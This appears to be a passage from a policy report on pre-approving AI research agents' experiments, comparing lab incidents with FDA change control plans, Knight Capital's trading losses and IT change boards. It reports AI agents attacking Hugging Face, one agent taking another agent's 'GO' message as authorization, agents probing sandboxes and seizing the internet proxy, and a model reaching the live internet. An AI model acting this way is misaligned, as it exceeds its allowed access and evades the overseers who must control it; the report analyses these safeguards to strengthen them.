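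OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on a set of recorded sessions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This supports automated approval of actions, although OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and chose sessions it already knew were bad. Instructing agents to ask first would have been a weaker safeguard than automated approval. One agent recognized that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face and waited, but when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorization. Approval therefore has to come through a channel that other agents can't write to.

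These cases are also a biased sample for judging prior approval, because they became incidents by getting past the existing limits. If a person turned down a dangerous run in 2026, no incident occurred and no company published a report about it.

### The delays that followed

The incidents caused harm and also delayed research. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said when it had planned to start that run, so the delay may have been shorter than 39 days. The company wrote that strengthening and testing its safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

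In late September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models, days after a model in training had reached the live internet. People learned of that breach within 18 minutes, so if it prompted the pause, quick detection did not prevent the delay. The Straits Times reported that the pause has since ended. It probably lasted about five weeks or less, because by 29 October OpenAI was describing how it monitored its frontier RL runs.

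Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes "a temporary halt in AI training", which sounds broader than a pause in some environments.

These delays are much longer than the waits that lighter review removes. In the earlier queue, a busy reviewer took 2.5 hours on average to decide on a request. A two-week pause lasts 336 hours, or about 134 of those waits. A project that needs one approval a day, with each run depending on the last, would save that much time only after about 134 days without those waits.

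The comparison depends heavily on how many projects a pause affects. If a pause stops five of a laboratory's 100 such projects, it takes up 1,680 project-hours, which lighter review across all 100 projects saves in about a week. OpenAI's pauses covered its most capable models, which are few but probably matter more than most of its other projects. Although other models took over most of Astra's processors in August, nobody outside the company can tell what the postponed experiments were worth.

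It is also unclear how much of the delay resulted from light review. No published account shows that OpenAI or Anthropic caused an incident by replacing a human approval with a faster method. OpenAI gave Astra's capabilities as a separate reason for tightening its safeguards, so it might have slowed some of this work even without the attack. OpenAI also spent part of the time on isolation and monitoring that it would have needed anyway for stronger models.

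Counting only the laboratory's lost hours leaves out the work these incidents caused for others. Hugging Face had to trace an intrusion across its servers, and the Australian government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. A laboratory that compared only its own time spent waiting for review with its own time lost to pauses would ignore this work when deciding how much review to drop.

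## Pre-authorization in medical devices, securities trading and software operations

Most public evidence on experiment envelopes comes from the companies that wrote the envelopes and covers only a short period. Other fields also set limits in advance instead of judging each case, and regulators or researchers have looked at the results. In the United States, makers of medical software can change a product under a plan that a regulator approved earlier, and stockbrokers must put automatic limits on the orders they send. Many IT departments let staff make routine changes without asking for approval.

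### Planned changes to medical software

A company that sells a medical device in the US generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for machine-learning software, which its maker can improve whenever more patient records come in. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that FDA's median review time was 162 days for the 168 machine-learning devices it authorized in 2024. Most used the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and their median was 151 days. At that pace, a maker that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before FDA had decided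 on the last.

A law of December 2022 lets device makers make planned changes without another application if they have a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes in the plan when it applies to sell the device, and FDA reviews the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. A description lists each change, how often it will happen, and whether software or a person will put it into effect. A protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and inform users, and it sets the criteria a new version must meet. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

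FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. These can include retraining on more data of the same kind or supporting a new make of scanner. A plan can't change the device's intended use. FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients a device is meant for don't belong in a plan, because it is hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A maker that releases a retrained model despite its missing the criteria has departed from the plan, and FDA can respond with seizure or a court order.

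*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it classifies correctly). The maker used no patient's data in more than one stage of training and testing. It also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

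Comparing each version only with the one before it allows a slow decline. If each update could lose two percentage points in a small subgroup (an invented margin), five updates could lose ten and each would still pass. FDA guards against a related kind of drift between products. The maker of a new device that claims equivalence to one with a plan must compare the new device with the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. A research team that renews an envelope every two weeks could likewise compare the agent's conduct with what people first checked, not with the previous two weeks.

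Few makers have used the plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA authorized the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and published its final guidance in December 2024, so the average for the whole period may understate recent use.

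Other counts of devices with predetermined change control plans disagree. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 devices in 2024 alone, including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, with data to April 2026, found only 34 AI radiology devices with plans. FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. FDA's public database and its summaries of individual devices conflicted for 9 of the 34, which may explain part of the difference. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 12 authorizations that referred to a plan in that quarter.

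Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers are keeping makers from using these plans. One may be that a plan often saves less time than the median review time suggests. Some changes need no new application, and a maker that changes its own device can sometimes use a Special 510(k), which took a median of 29 days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 170.5 for a traditional 510(k). A plan also obliges the maker to design tests for changes it may never make, so, like an envelope, it is worthwhile only if it is used enough.

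Outsiders can't easily judge how well the plans work. In 72 percent of cases, public documents covered all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for. None of the radiology summaries included continuous monitoring or triggers for retraining. These counts don't measure whether changes made under a plan left devices better or worse for patients.

The comparison with research agents holds for narrow, repeated changes. An approved training template with a few adjustable settings is close to FDA's description of changes, and a rule that the larger test may run only if the new data order wins two of three pairs works like one of its acceptance criteria. The comparison does not hold for exploratory work. FDA wants changes that the maker understands well enough to specify and test in advance, while researchers run exploratory experiments mostly because they can't predict the results that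 precisely.

The two arrangements also control different steps. An FDA plan governs what reaches patients, so a device maker can train and discard any number of candidate models. An experiment envelope has to govern the experiments themselves, since an agent can do harm while running one. An FDA plan is therefore closer to the decision to give staff a new model. That decision seemed a poor fit for an envelope because each new model is different, but FDA's practice suggests an exception for minor updates to a model already in use, provided that its purpose, tests and pass marks stay the same.

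FDA has not settled how to treat automated reviewers either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge model selects. It notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that act as judges, and that a 2026 FDA discussion paper asks how to evaluate a supervisory agent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the plans for setting the limits of change in advance, but notes that FDA had not authorized any generative AI device and that the next jump in capability may test the system's limits. The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined in advance from a new assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be.

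### Automatic limits on trading, and Knight Capital

Brokers' software sends orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls that block orders exceeding a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC wanted to protect other traders and the market as well as the broker.

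The best-known failure under the rule happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight lost over $460 million on orders its software sent in about 45 minutes.

Knight had installed new code on the router that sends its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customer orders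 were complete, which resulted in 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

The missing control was an automatic block on new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. The router also lacked a check that compared the orders leaving it with those that had come in. Knight did have other safeguards:

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The router created the excess orders |
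| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
| A screen that showed positions | It sent no alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

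Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second. At that rate, a person who took ten minutes to notice the problem and cut the connection would have stopped them at about $1.5 billion. A hypothetical automatic limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped them in under three and a half minutes.

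Knight's staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. They tried to fix it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old function there too and made the problem worse. OpenAI's central stop system avoids this difficulty because people can use it to halt a research job before they understand what went wrong.

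In 2011 Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule, but it didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. A laboratory could make the same mistake by testing every limit in an envelope but never asking which limits are missing.

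Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it lost in the incident, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is strong evidence against relying on people to watch a screen, but it doesn't show how well the required limits work, because Knight lacked them. Orders blocked by a limit leave no public record, so nobody outside the firms can count the errors the rule has prevented.

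Two features of the rule would suit research agents well. It applies to a firm's total orders as well as to each order, just as a cumulative compute limit covers a project split into 25 runs. It also requires a firm to check orders just before they reach the market, after all its own software has acted on them. A research agent can turn one approved request into hundreds of jobs, much as Knight's router multiplied its customers' orders, so a laboratory needs to check what the agent sends just before it reaches the cluster or the internet.

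Limits on totals work less well for data and network access, which have no common unit like the dollar. The larger difference is that trading software does not look for ways around its limits. Knight's router ran the wrong instructions, and a simple block would have stopped it. Some of OpenAI's agents searched for a weakness when a sandbox stopped them, and others took control of the service between them and the internet. Limits for such agents have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them, so testing them only against ordinary errors is not enough.

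### Routine changes to running software

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, uses the term "standard changes" for common, low-risk changes that follow a documented procedure, such as replacing a failed disk or adding a server from a template. The organization approves the procedure once, and staff then use it without asking for approval each time. Other changes often go to a change advisory board, a group that meets to decide on them in batches. If the board meets weekly, a change that becomes ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average.

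The best-known evidence on such boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now part of Google. DORA surveys people who build and run software and measures how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures, and what share of changes cause a failure. In its 2019 survey of about 1,000 people, those whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to belong to the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower failure rate. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by DORA researchers, had also reported that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery but was not correlated with the share of changes that failed.

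The 2.6 figure overstates the case against boards, because a team's performance score includes how long changes take, and a board almost inevitably lengthens that. The finding on failures is more informative, but it relies on respondents' own estimates at one point in time. A company that has had serious outages may set up a board in response, and a bank may have both stricter approvals and riskier systems than a startup. Either pattern would hide some of a board's benefit. The survey also can't detect whether boards prevent very rare disasters. A board that stopped one disastrous change in 10,000 would lower the failure rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for respondents to notice.

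DORA's explanation is that people far from the work can't judge a change from its description, and that delay leads teams to combine many changes into larger, riskier releases. It recommends review by a colleague during development, with automated tests to catch mistakes. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people focused on AI and found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable software, so the 2019 result may no longer hold when agents write most of the changes. The company that doubled its output with AI is a more reassuring case, since its records showed no sudden drop in quality.

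The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted Knight's losses. This does not contradict DORA, because a second technician would have compared eight servers and found the one that differed, which is very different from a board reading a summary of the plan. Software could have made the same comparison in seconds. For research agents, this favors checking particular facts, such as whether the test environment really has no internet connection, over having a committee read proposals.

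Many of the sandbox requests that interrupt coding agents, such as requests to run the single test command that OpenAI advises teams to allow, would make good standard changes. Rules that allow every command beginning with "python" lack the documented procedure that makes a standard change safe. Staff replacing a disk follow steps that others have carried out many times, whereas an agent with such a rule can write a new program each time. A team can instead approve one exact script, which serves as the procedure, and withdraw the approval if the script causes a failure.
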